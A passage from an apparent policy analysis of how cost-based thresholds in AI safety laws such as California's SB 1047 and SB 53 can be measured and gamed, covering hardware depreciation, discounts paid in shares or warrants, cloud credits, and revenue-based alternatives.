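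Because so few people paid the list price, raising it cost a manufacturer almost nothing. Doctors kept the difference between Medicare's payment and the real price, so they made more money by prescribing drugs with inflated list prices. TAP Pharmaceutical Products, which sold the cancer drug Lupron, agreed in 2001 to pay $875 million to settle criminal charges and civil claims, some of them about this practice. The abuse occurred even with independent publishers. Insurers and health plans later accused the publisher First DataBank and the wholesaler McKesson of raising the standard mark-up on hundreds of drugs from 20% to 25%, and McKesson settled for $350 million.

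With compute, the incentive can be the opposite. A cloud company that wanted to keep a favoured customer under a threshold would cut its list price. This would cost the company little if its big customers all pay other prices, but it would lose some revenue from customers whose discounts are a percentage of the list price.

Congress replaced the benchmark in a 2003 law. Since 2005 Medicare has based payment for most of these drugs on the "average sales price", which is what the manufacturer took in per unit:

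average sales price = (sales revenue − discounts and rebates) ÷ units sold

Medicare normally pays doctors a drug's average sales price plus 6%. A cloud provider that sold 10 million chip-hours at a list price of $6.16 and 90 million under contract at $2.46 would have an average sales price of $2.83, less than half its list price.

Manufacturers report the figure within 30 days of the end of each quarter, and a senior executive or a delegate certifies it. They must subtract volume discounts, prompt-payment discounts, most rebates, and free goods that depend on a purchase. Medicare combines the reports, weighted by sales volume, and publishes a payment rate, so doctors don't have to calculate it themselves.

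The law sets fines of up to $10,000, before inflation adjustments, for each misreported price for each day that Medicare used it. The health department's inspector general also compares the reported average sales prices with another average price that manufacturers file for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. If a drug's average sales price stays more than 5% above the Medicaid figure, Medicare can pay a lower rate. In 2015 the drug maker Sandoz paid $12.64 million to settle allegations that it had misreported its prices.

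The system is much better than its predecessor, but slow. Sales from January to March set the payment rates for July to September. With the same lag, a developer that started a B200 run in July 2026 would have used prices mostly from before the doubling that spring. Reporting has also been incomplete. Some manufacturers did not have to report until 2022, and the inspector general repeatedly found missing data from companies that did.

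Manufacturers can still leave some discounts out of the formula. They don't subtract genuine fees for services they buy from their customers, so they could label a discount as a service fee. Where the rules don't cover something, a manufacturer may make "reasonable assumptions", much as SB 1047 let a developer make a reasonable assessment. A cloud company would have similar options, such as charging full price for the chips and giving away the storage.

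A compute version would at least take the calculation away from the developer, if the developer and the seller are different companies. Google rents out chips and also trains its own models on them, so it has no sale to report for its own training runs.

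## Valuing hardware the developer owns

A developer that trains on its own chips gets no bill for the training run. It bought the chips months or years earlier and will use them for other work afterwards, so someone has to decide how much of their cost to assign to one model.

### Three values for one chip-hour

An hour on a chip the developer owns has at least three defensible values. Its actual cost is a share of what the developer spent to buy and run the chip. Its forgone rent is what an outside customer would have paid the developer for that hour. Its market rent is the going price of an hour on a similar chip elsewhere.

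Actual cost is usually the lowest, because a company that rents out chips has to cover the same purchase and running costs, make up for the hours when no customer wants its chips, and make a profit. *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), by the research organisation Epoch AI, treated cloud prices as an upper bound on training costs because they include the seller's margin. Forgone rent tends to fall between actual cost and market rent. An owner with no sales team would probably have to offer a discount, and its data centre may lack the storage and support that cloud customers pay for.

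Some developers rent out their own clusters. SpaceX, whose xAI division trains the Grok models, charges its competitor Anthropic $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure*. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes the capacity as a cluster of more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, which would make the rent nearly $7.80 per chip-hour. That is far above ordinary H100 rents, so the payment may cover more than this one cluster.

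Scarcity can push forgone rent above market rent. When chips are sold out, an owner can rent to the highest bidder, while an average of posted prices still includes offers that no customer can accept. Early in 2026, for example, B200s drew spot bids of $14. A shortage can also make actual cost the highest of the three, if a developer buys chips at peak prices and rents then fall.

Ageing can have the same effect. Companies usually charge an equal part of a chip's price to each year of its expected life, but its rent falls as faster chips arrive. Suppose an H100 costs its owner $1.53 an hour throughout a four-year life, and its market rent in the last year is $1.20. In that year, the base run has an actual cost of $107 million, compared with $84 million at market rent. After four years, the owner has written off the whole purchase price and pays only for running the chip. At 10 cents an hour,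 the actual cost of the same run on the same chips drops to $7 million.

### How long a server lasts

The simplest way to calculate actual cost spreads the purchase price evenly over the hours in which the developer expects to use the chip:

actual cost per hour = purchase price ÷ (useful life in years × 8,760 × share of hours in use) + running cost per hour

Suppose that an H100 costs $40,000 including its share of the server and network, that it is in use 80% of the time, and that power costs $0.10 an hour. With a four-year life, the chip works for 28,032 hours, each hour costs $1.53, and the base run costs $107 million. With a six-year life, each hour costs $1.05 and the base run costs $74 million. The run therefore crosses the $100 million threshold only if the developer estimates that its chips will last less than about four years and four months.

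Large technology companies have crossed that line. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that common server lives have risen from three or four years to five or six. In early 2025 Amazon cut the life of some of its equipment from six years back to five because AI technology was developing faster, while Meta extended the life of most of its servers to five and a half. Alphabet and Microsoft still used six years in June 2026, according to *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*, by 李 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The table applies these lives to the illustration.

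| Useful life | Who uses it | Cost per chip-hour | Base run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Some critics of current practice | $2.00 | $141 million |
| 4 years | Common in the past | $1.53 | $107 million |
| 5 years | Amazon, for some equipment | $1.24 | $87 million |
| 5.5 years | Meta, for most servers | $1.14 | $80 million |
| 6 years | Alphabet and Microsoft | $1.05 | $74 million |

The investor Michael Burry thinks the longer useful lives are wrong. In late 2025 he called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the industry would understate its depreciation (the yearly charge for equipment losing value) by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagrees. In November 2026 he argued that software can keep old hardware productive for longer (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*).

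AI chips seem to last for years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google's cloud kept one Nvidia chip in service until nine years after its launch, and that Microsoft's cloud kept another for eight. On a research cluster with more than 1,000 A100s and H100s, operators replaced fewer than 1% of the chips a year. But Zeoli also argues that a chip generates most of its revenue early, which equal yearly charges don't reflect. Frontier runs usually get the newest chips, so equal charges probably understate how much of the chips' value a run uses up.

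Cooper is not persuaded that the current useful lives are unreasonable. Under accounting rules, a useful life is how long the company itself expects to use the equipment, so two companies with different plans can correctly choose different lives for the same chip. That is a fair defence of the companies' accounts, but it is a problem for a legal threshold, because two developers could perform the base run on identical chips and honestly report $74 million and $107 million.

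Companies subtract the expected resale value of hardware before they spread its cost, so a short life doesn't guarantee a high figure. If the developer in the illustration plans to sell its chips after three years for $16,000 each, the base run costs $87 million, the same as with a five-year life and no resale value.

Cooper also points out that a company that overestimates how long its equipment will last eventually has to raise its future charges or report a loss when it retires the equipment early. Amazon recorded about $920 million in such charges when it shortened the estimated lives of its equipment. This correction comes too late for a threshold, because companies apply a changed estimate only to future years. A training run that a developer valued at $74 million would keep that value even if the chips wore out two years sooner than planned.

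The usual commercial pressures would not push the reported training cost up either. Assuming a longer hardware life lowers that cost and raises reported profits, so a developer near the threshold and its shareholders would both favor it. A listed company has auditors who question its estimates, but they look at depreciation across the whole company and have no particular reason to check the share assigned to one training run.

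### Idle time, networks, interest and shared use

The useful life is only one of the choices. Each row below changes one assumption in the illustration and keeps the rest.

| Assumption | Base run, four-year life | Base run, six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | $107 million | $74 million |
| Chips in use 90% of the time | $96 million | $66 million |
| Chips in use 60% of the time | $141 million | $96 million |
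| Cluster network left out | $88 million | $61 million |
| 10% yearly financing cost added | $133 million | $99 million |
| Training pays only for power | $7 million | $7 million |

The illustration assigns the cost of idle chip hours to the work the chips do, in proportion to the hours each job uses. But a developer could argue that idle chips are a general business expense, like an empty office, and spread the purchase price over all the hours in the four years, idle or not. The base run would then cost $87 million.

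A developer could similarly argue that the network connecting the servers is a shared facility and leave it out. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, assumed that the network makes up 19% of the cost of a cluster's hardware. Leaving it out lowers the four-year figure to $88 million. This is hard to justify, since a run on 20,000 chips could not work without the network.

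Whether to count buildings, cooling and power equipment is harder to decide. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data centre needs $14 billion of these items for every $30 billion of computing hardware. At that ratio, they would add about $18,700 per chip to the illustration and, if they last 15 years, about $12 million to the cost of the base run. US accounting rules don't require companies to depreciate the parts of a facility separately, as Cooper explains, whereas international rules do when a part is a significant share of the cost. Two companies with identical data centres could therefore report different yearly depreciation charges.

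Financing has a larger effect. A developer that spends $40,000 on a chip gives up whatever else the money could have earned, or pays interest on a loan. Economists include this by calculating the equal yearly payment that would repay the purchase with interest over the chip's life:

yearly payment = purchase price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly rate and n is the life in years. At 10%, the payment on a six-year chip is $9,184, compared with $6,667 without financing, and the base run costs $99 million instead of $74 million. Ordinary depreciation leaves out the cost of financing. A company that borrowed to buy the chips reports the interest elsewhere in its accounts, while one that used its own cash reports no financing cost.

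Disagreement could be widest when a cluster both trains models and runs finished ones for customers. The obvious method is to divide the cluster's cost between the two uses by chip-hours, but companies have others. A developer might say that it built the cluster to serve customers and that training only fills the quiet hours, so the training run should be charged only for its electricity. The base run would then cost $7 million. Dividing the cost by revenue would give much the same result, because a training run earns nothing while it is under way.

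Even the purchase price depends on when the developer buys. Epoch AI cites estimates that an H100 server cost about $34,000 per chip in 2023 and about $23,700 for the largest cloud companies by 2025. With networking included and a four-year hardware life, the base run costs $112 million at the 2023 price and $80 million at the 2025 price, so the later, larger buyer appears to spend less on the same run.

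### What the same runs would have cost to rent

Cottier and colleagues, of Epoch AI and Stanford University, used two methods to estimate the costs of leading models released up to the end of 2023. The study's prices are now out of date, but it is still the most detailed comparison of owning and renting hardware for particular models.

Their amortised method charges each run for the value that the hardware lost while the run was using it. It starts with the purchase price of the chips, servers and network. It then reduces that price for the time between the hardware becoming available and the start of training, on the assumption that hardware loses about 28% of its remaining value each year. The cost of the run is approximately:

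value at the start of training × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The 0.32 is the continuously compounded yearly rate at which the hardware loses value. Electricity is added separately. Unlike equal yearly charges, this method charges more for a chip when it is new than when it is old. For the $40,000 chip with power at $0.10 an hour, the base run costs $110 million on new hardware, $82 million on year-old hardware and $61 million on two-year-old hardware. These figures exclude idle time and financing, which would raise them.

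Cottier and colleagues' cloud-price method multiplies chip-hours by a rental price, and the resulting costs were about twice as high on average. They normally used the price for a three-year commitment, because quotes they had requested from cloud companies were often well below the posted rates. On-demand list prices, which are higher, would have widened the gap.

The table gives both estimates for four models, with the cost that other evidence suggests where there is any.

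| Model | Amortised cost | Cloud-price cost | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | $40 million | More than $78 million | |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | $30 million | $192 million | |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | $0.7 million | $1.5 million | $1.98 million |
| BLOOM-176B (an open research project) | $0.8 million | $2.0 million | About $1.2 million |

The cloud-price figure for GPT-4 comes from a chart by Voronoi, and the figure for Gemini Ultra comes from Voronoi's *Charted*. The ratio of cloud price to amortised cost is close to the average of two for GPT-4 and more than six for Gemini Ultra. A $100 million threshold would have covered Gemini Ultra at cloud prices but exempted it at amortised cost.

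Cottier and colleagues give two reasons for Gemini Ultra's low amortised cost. Google trained it on its own chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), and so avoided the mark-up that buyers of Nvidia's chips pay. Google had also announced the TPUs about two years before training, and in the study's model they had lost more than half their value by the time of training. The estimate is very uncertain, since Cottier and colleagues consider their TPU figures accurate only to within a factor of five. That would put the true cost between $6 million and $150 million, still below the cloud-price figure.

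Only the two smaller models, BLOOM and OPT, can be checked against evidence from outside the study. BLOOM's cost, inferred from its grant and its energy use, was closer to the amortised estimate. OPT's training log recorded a rate of $2,500 an hour, which puts its cost above both estimates. The factor of two is therefore a reasonable average for models from before 2024, but a poor rule for converting one company's actual cost into a market value.

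More recent work suggests that the gap has not closed. Epoch AI modelled a large US data centre filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems and found that owning it costs about $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing hardware, including financing, buildings and staff. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, reports recent rental deals at about $16 million per megawatt a year, nearly twice as much. The rentals are for a newer Nvidia generation, Vera Rubin, which may account for some of the difference. In Epoch AI's model, the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data centre also depends on how long the computing hardware lasts. It is about $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

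At the frontier, the choice between the two methods no longer affects coverage. The most expensive training run known in July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4, according to Poleg, who uses Epoch AI's amortised figures. That is about $400 million, which is well above the threshold even without using rental prices.

### Chips that developers design themselves

Actual cost is hardest to establish when the developer also designed the chip. Google designs its TPUs, and the chip company Broadcom arranges their manufacture and sells them to Google. Epoch AI estimates that each seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, costs Broadcom about $5,000 to produce and Google about $12,000 to buy. Most of the difference is Broadcom's profit margin, which Epoch AI puts at around 60% of the price. LongPort's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* reports a sale of about 400,000 of these chips to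 Anthropic for about $10 billion, or $25,000 each, although that price may include the surrounding equipment.

So the same chip can be valued at $5,000, $12,000 or $25,000, depending on who makes it and who buys it. Google's actual cost is presumably the $12,000 it pays. If Google took over Broadcom's part of the work, its cost could fall towards $5,000 without any change to the chip or the models trained on it. Amazon is closer to that position because it owns the chip designer Annapurna Labs. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, while an H100 sells for more than $20,000. The Trainium2 has about two-thirds of the H100's rated speed, so the price gap is far larger than the performance gap.

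The manufacturing price also leaves out the cost of designing the chip. The 2023 Epoch AI study warned that Google might pay less per hour for its TPUs than its customers do, but had first paid to develop several generations of them. Adding a share of the design cost requires a forecast of how many chips the company will make. If a design costs $2 billion, for example, each chip's share is $2,000 when the company makes a million chips and $20,000 when it makes 100,000. US accounting rules generally treat research and development as an expense in the year it occurs, so most of the design cost would never appear in the chips' recorded cost.

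Cottier and colleagues faced this problem with an earlier TPU, the v4. They estimated that it cost about $2,200 to manufacture and that an Nvidia-style chip with equal performance would sell for about $12,100. Because the v4 had no sale price, they used a figure in between, about $5,200. This compromise was sensible for a study of long-run trends, but a developer could defend the low figure and a regulator the high one.

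An Ironwood chip can perform 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Assuming it works half as fast in 16-bit, as an H100 does, 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation take about 30 million chip-hours. If the chips last four years and are in use 80% of the time, the run's share of their cost is $5 million at Broadcom's production cost, $13 million at Google's price and $27 million at Anthropic's. Even doubled to include servers and networks, these figures are far below $100 million. Renting B200s, which are about as fast, would have cost between $71 million and $153 million in the spring of 2026.

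### Whether an imputed cost solves the problem

The argument that an imputed-cost rule such as SB 1047's removes the difficulties of owned hardware has four premises:

1. The law should treat two identical training runs alike, whether the developer owns its chips or rents them.
2. An imputed cost depends only on the amount of compute used and its market price.
3. The developer's logs show how much compute it used, and its accounting choices cannot change that amount.
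4. The compute has a market price, which is the same for every developer.

If all four are true, useful lives, idle time, networks, financing and design costs stop mattering, and an owner's figure matches a renter's.

Treating owners and renters equally is a policy judgement, and it can burden companies with little money, which legislators adopted the dollar threshold partly to spare. A startup that buys old chips cheaply may spend $40 million on a run that would cost $110 million to rent, and an imputed-cost rule would treat it as a rich company. Equal treatment still seems right because the rule exists to identify powerful models, and the startup's model is as powerful as one that a renter trained with the same compute.

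The claims about the formula and the logs are mostly right, although logs can be incomplete and people could disagree about whether to count hours or operations. A developer would still find it much harder to hide 20 million chip-hours than to add a year to its estimate of how long its servers will last.

The premise about market price is the weak one. It holds for H100s, apart from disagreements over which price to use. But to price a chip that nobody rents, someone has to choose a rented equivalent, and that choice can change the result substantially. Google's Ironwood, for example, can be compared with Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB200. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives Ironwood's peak speed as about 92% of Blackwell's. It also relays an estimate that TPUs sustain a higher share of their peak speed, which could make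 the two equal in practice, and a claim by Google that Ironwood costs 44% less to own than a GB200 server. At the B200's April rent of $4.95 an hour, the run would be priced at about $138 million if the chips are matched by peak speed, or about $83 million if they are matched by ownership cost.

Matching by ownership cost relies on Google's own purchasing, which the rule was supposed to exclude. Matching by speed is better, and it would rule out the lowest figure. The growing outside market for TPUs should also help, because it provides a price that Google's internal arrangements don't determine. Epoch AI notes that Google was the only direct customer for these chips until sales to companies such as Anthropic began in 2026. A purchase price still has to be converted into an hourly rent, though, which again means choosing a useful life.

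A regulator could avoid the matching by publishing a single price per operation, based on one reference chip, but that would turn the cost-based threshold into a threshold on operations. At $2.64 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, for example, a $100 million threshold would equal 5.4 × 10^25 operations, and that number would change whenever the regulator updated the price.

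## Discounts, credits and compute paid for in shares

When a developer rents chips for a training run, the bill may leave out part of what the developer paid. The companies that sell compute to large AI developers often also invest in them, lend them money and resell their models. A provider can lower the price of a chip-hour and collect the difference in shares or in some other form. Under a threshold based on actual cost, someone has to decide whether to count that difference.

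### What makes a discount genuine

A genuine volume discount is a lower price that a seller offers because an order is large or long, with the buyer giving nothing else in return. Cloud providers have good reasons to offer one. Renting 20,000 chips to one customer for years takes fewer salespeople than renting them to hundreds of small customers, and leaves fewer chips idle. Banks may also charge the provider less interest when a long contract secures its income.

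A price cut that the developer pays for in another way looks the same on the bill. To tell them apart, ask what the provider would charge if the other terms disappeared. If it would still charge $1.30 an hour without getting any of the developer's shares, the discount is genuine. If it would charge $1.80, the shares are paying the other 50 cents. The full price, leaving aside the compute itself, is:

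full price = cash bill + value of whatever else the provider receives − value of whatever else the developer receives

Suppose a developer rents the base run's 70.2 million chip-hours at $1.30 each, for a bill of $91 million, and also gives the provider warrants (rights to buy the developer's shares later at a fixed price) worth $35 million. The bill is below the $100 million threshold, but the full price is $126 million. A rough value for the warrants is enough to show that the run exceeds the threshold, because any value over $8.7 million takes the total past $100 million.

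But if the provider bought the warrants for $35 million in cash, they were an ordinary investment rather than a hidden payment, and the compute still cost $91 million. The table starts from the same $91 million bill and changes the other terms.

| Other terms of the deal | Full price of the base run |
|---|---|
| None | $91 million |
| Developer gives warrants worth $35 million | $126 million |
| Developer gives the same warrants and the provider pays $35 million for them | $91 million |
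| Developer pays a year early, with money that could have earned 10% | $100.4 million |
| Developer agrees to use no other cloud, in return for 20 cents off each hour | $105 million |
| Provider gives the developer shares worth $20 million | $71 million |

The exclusivity row is the hardest to work out in practice. Shares have a price, and interest rates give a value for early payment, but nobody sells early access to a developer's models or a promise of exclusivity separately.

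Cloud credits are vouchers for a provider's services. Providers give them free to small startups as marketing, but a developer may also pay for them in shares. For example, a provider might invest $60 million in cash and $40 million in credits in a developer, in return for $100 million of shares. If the developer then performs the base run at $1.90 an hour and uses all its credits, it pays $93 million in cash, but the run costs it $133 million because it gave $40 million of shares for the credits.

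The face value of credits can also overstate what the compute is worth. If the developer can spend them only at a list price, such as the $6.88 per H100-hour that AWS charged in April, $40 million in credits buys 5.8 million hours. Those hours are worth about $15 million at Silicon Data's May price of $2.64.

### What the partners disclose

In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes how the developers agreed to spend much of the money they raised on their investors' clouds. For example, Google had invested about $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google.

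One of the companies had said publicly that its investment decisions were separate from its cloud deals, but FTC staff found internal documents suggesting that several of the companies saw a link between the two. One provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for its partnership.

Besides cash and shares, several providers gained access to their partners' core technology, and one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019 and, according to press reports, had a right to up to $92 billion of OpenAI's profits. The FTC report quotes a 2024 Microsoft filing that put its "total funding commitments" to OpenAI at $13 billion. That total can't be turned into a price for compute. Even if Microsoft published a price, it would be difficult to subtract the value of the exclusivity and the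 technology from it.

The staff found that some partners paid much less than certain advertised rates. The staff did not study the prices other large customers negotiated privately, so they could not tell whether the partners' discounts were unusual. The discounted rates remain confidential.

Anthropic's filing to go public gives newer and much larger figures. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, even if it doesn't use the capacity. To work out an hourly price, an outsider would need to know how many chip-hours these sums buy, but Anthropic redacted the relevant terms. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists prices per pod of chips and the units of capacity that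 unlock Amazon's funding among the missing details. US securities rules let a company withhold contract terms that it keeps confidential and that are not material to investors. A price difference of a few cents per chip-hour may well be immaterial to an investor, even where it would decide whether an AI law applies.

The research newsletter Cape Fear Advisors found in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that the suppliers' filings include the Google and Amazon deals only as part of larger totals.

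According to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more in financing, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Amazon can also recover some older loans by paying Anthropic less under their other contracts. A regulator who looked only at cash transfers between the two companies would miss that repayment.

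Broadcom, which leases chips to an Anthropic subsidiary, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent. Rijo reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. If a developer paid the base run's $91 million bill with such notes, it would spend no cash during training, so a threshold that counted only cash payments would put the run's cost at zero. The developer would owe $119 million three years later, and accountants would usually treat the extra $28 million as a cost of borrowing.

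### Shares that go to the customer

In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD gave its customer OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025). OpenAI earns the shares in stages, and gets all of them only if purchases reach six gigawatts of AMD chips (the industry measures large orders by the electricity the chips use) and AMD's share price reaches $600.

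The warrant's text describes it as a "material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the purchase contract, which makes it look much more like a rebate than the way "to further align strategic interests" that OpenAI announced.

At $600 a share, the full 160 million shares would be worth about $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. Meta received a similar warrant, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2026). On a call about that deal, AMD (2026) told investors to expect revenue of "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt". The rebate could therefore offset much of the chips' cost, although AMD's revenue estimate is too vague to give a price per chip.

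OpenAI can also earn AMD shares when another company buys the chips on its behalf. If a cloud provider bought the chips and rented them to OpenAI, AMD's rebate would appear on neither the provider's purchase bill nor OpenAI's rental bill. A developer near a threshold would want to subtract the value of shares it received this way from its compute cost, and to leave out the value of any shares it gave its own suppliers.

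### Bundles, dates and shared contracts

A provider that sells a developer several things at once can shift part of the price of one item to another. For example, a $130 million package might list $90 million for the base run's chips and $40 million for storage and engineering support, even though the chips would cost $140 million and the services $20 million if sold separately. US accounting rules usually require the seller to divide the package price in proportion to the items' separate prices, which would assign about $114 million to the chips.

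The same rules help deal with side agreements, because they require a seller to treat two contracts with one customer as a single contract if it signs them at about the same time and negotiates them as a package. If a developer put its warrants in a separate investment agreement, its supplier might therefore still have to account for them as part of the compute contract.

A cloud provider could also move part of the price of compute into sales fees, which is less obvious. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays cloud providers a fee when it sells Claude through them, and that these sales make up nearly half its total. If a smaller developer had $500 million of such sales, raising the fee by five percentage points would cost it $25 million. Its provider could take the same amount off the compute bill, which would lower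 the cost of the base run from $116 million to $91 million, and still collect as much as before.

The timing of a run can also affect its price. A five-year contract might charge $1.20 an hour in the first year and 20 cents more each year, for an average of $1.60. A developer that performs the base run in the first year pays $84 million, but the run would cost $112 million at the contract's average price. The average is the better measure because the developer gets the low early price only by agreeing to higher prices later.

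The value of shares depends on the date too. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares privately in May and June 2026 at the equivalent of $58.90 each. In November, Anthropic (2026) priced its public offering at $83 a share. A provider that accepted $35 million of shares at the earlier price would have held $49 million worth by November, which would raise the full price of the base run from $126 million to $141 million. US accounting rules require a seller paid in shares to value them at the start of the contract. Like SB 1047's price date, this fixes the figure before training begins.

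Two companies may value the same securities differently, even on the same date. At the end of September, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. A gap of about 12% would change the value of the hypothetical $35 million of warrants by roughly $4 million. That wouldn't change the result in this case, but it would if the total were $98 million.

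A developer with a minimum payment may pay for hours it doesn't use, which raises the question of whether a run's cost should include them. If the developer uses only 80% of the hours it has bought at $1.30 each, including the unused hours raises the cost of each hour used to about $1.63 and the cost of the base run to $114 million. The developer could also argue, like an owner that trains in quiet hours, that a run using spare hours adds nothing to its costs.

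One contract often covers both training and serving (running finished models for customers). The FTC staff found that developers could use their committed spending for either, and Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, fungible pool", according to Rijo. A developer might buy twice the base run's hours at $1.30 each, half for training and half for serving, and give the provider $35 million of warrants. Splitting the total cost by hours puts the training run at $109 million. If the developer assigns all the warrants to serving, the run costs $91 million. If the contract also charges $1.00 for training hours and $1.60 for serving hours, the run costs only $70 million, although the developer pays the same total.

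If the chips are the same, dividing the cost by hours is harder to manipulate, though priority access at busy times might justify a somewhat higher price for serving.

### Investors that are not affiliates

An affiliate is a company that controls another, is controlled by it, or has the same controller. Amazon and Google may sell compute to Anthropic on special terms without being its affiliates. According to Zinner, their agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) explains that the company's strategic partners hold mostly non-voting shares. A company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a separate trust chooses most of the board.

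Rules on disclosing deals with insiders can miss these investors for the same reason. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the filing identifies related parties by their voting shares, so Anthropic's largest business relationships fall outside the sections meant to reveal such ties.

A supplier that doesn't control a developer can still gain from charging it a low price. An investor that owns 12% of a developer gets back roughly 12 cents of every dollar it gives up in a discount, through the higher value of its shares. That alone is a weak incentive, but an investment can be worth far more than the supply contract. Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic had promised to spend with it. A 0.1% rise in their value would be worth $239 million to Amazon, more than the whole base run costs under most market prices.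 Anthropic is much too large for a $100 million threshold to matter to it, but the backer of a smaller developer could have a similar incentive to offer a discount.

A cloud company that invests in a developer may also prefer to charge it a high price for compute. It could overpay for the developer's shares by $50 million and overcharge for compute by the same amount. Neither company would gain or lose overall, but the cloud company would report higher sales. The price an investor charges could therefore be too high or too low, and a regulator would have to compare it with prices in deals between unrelated companies, as tax authorities do under the arm's-length principle.

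### When a discount changes an imputed cost

An imputed-cost test does not depend on what the developer paid, so a private discount affects the result only if private contract prices enter the market average. Suppose providers sell half of all H100-hours publicly at $4.00 and half under private contracts at $1.30, for an average of $2.65. The 8-bit version of the base run costs $140 million at the public price and $93 million at the average. If the private buyers also gave their providers warrants worth 50 cents an hour, the private price was really $1.80, which raises the average to $2.90 and the cost of the run to $102 million.

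A developer could thus escape the threshold because other companies gave warrants to their suppliers, even if it had no such deal itself. A regulator that included private contracts in the average would have to ask companies about shares, credits and side agreements, since a survey of billed prices alone would make the average too low.

### The developer's case for the discounted price

A developer can argue that a large discount is the market price for an order of that size. Buyers of 70 million chip-hours don't pay the rate meant for customers who need eight chips for an afternoon. Advertised discounts support this. The FTC report cites a guide that describes 6% as a reasonable discount for a customer committing $1 million a year to AWS, whereas Google publicly offered about 56% off some AI chips for a three-year commitment.

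This is a strong argument against using list prices, but it doesn't show that the price at scale is below $1.42. Taking 56% off Google's July list price of $11.06 leaves $4.87 an hour, and the base run costs $342 million at that rate. The best evidence for a lower price is that some one-year contracts cost $1.45 an hour in October 2025. A huge order lasting several years might well have cost $1.30 then, though one-year prices rose sharply over the following months.

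Large buyers can also pay more. Anthropic, for example, may be paying SpaceX nearly $7.80 per chip-hour. Buyers that need a lot of capacity quickly, as Anthropic did, may have little bargaining power.

The argument is most convincing when a provider charges several large customers the same cash price and owns shares in none of them. A developer that can show this should be able to use the discounted price. A developer whose supplier is also an investor in it would have to show that the supplier offers similar terms to customers it has not invested in, and the contracts that could prove this are mostly confidential.

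## Thresholds based on spending, revenue or operations alone

California's next attempt was SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of what the compute cost. Its heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, combine the same two thresholds.

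### Why revenue is harder to game

SB 53 doesn't directly explain the switch, but it gives criteria for future thresholds. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. It should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before they start training, and that outsiders can verify. Developers could apply SB 1047's price test before training, but the test wasn't simple and outsiders couldn't verify it.

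Revenue works better as a threshold. Companies already calculate it for investors and tax authorities, auditors often check the total, and a developer knows last year's figure before it begins this year's training. New York also chose revenue for consistency. Governor Hochul presented the agreed version of RAISE as building on California's law so that the two states would share a benchmark.

Revenue is also expensive to manipulate, because a developer usually has to sell less to lower it. By contrast, the developer can lower its imputed compute cost for free by picking a different price index.

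Sales through cloud companies are an exception. Suppose customers pay $520 million for a developer's models, $300 million of it through a cloud provider that keeps a fifth. If the developer counts as the seller in the cloud sales, its revenue is $520 million and the provider's $60 million share is an expense. If the provider counts as the seller, the developer's revenue is only $460 million, and it escapes the heavier duties. Under US accounting rules, which company counts as the seller depends mainly on who controls the service before the customer receives it, and the two companies can change who has control by rewriting their contract.

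### Labs with money but few sales

The main weakness of a revenue test is that a company can train a powerful model before it has anything to sell. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. If such a lab trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would still require it to report serious safety incidents and to publish a short report when it released the model, but not to publish a safety plan. If the lab kept the model for its own use, it would not have to publish the short report either.

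A test based on the previous calendar year also reacts slowly. A developer with $100 million in revenue in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028.

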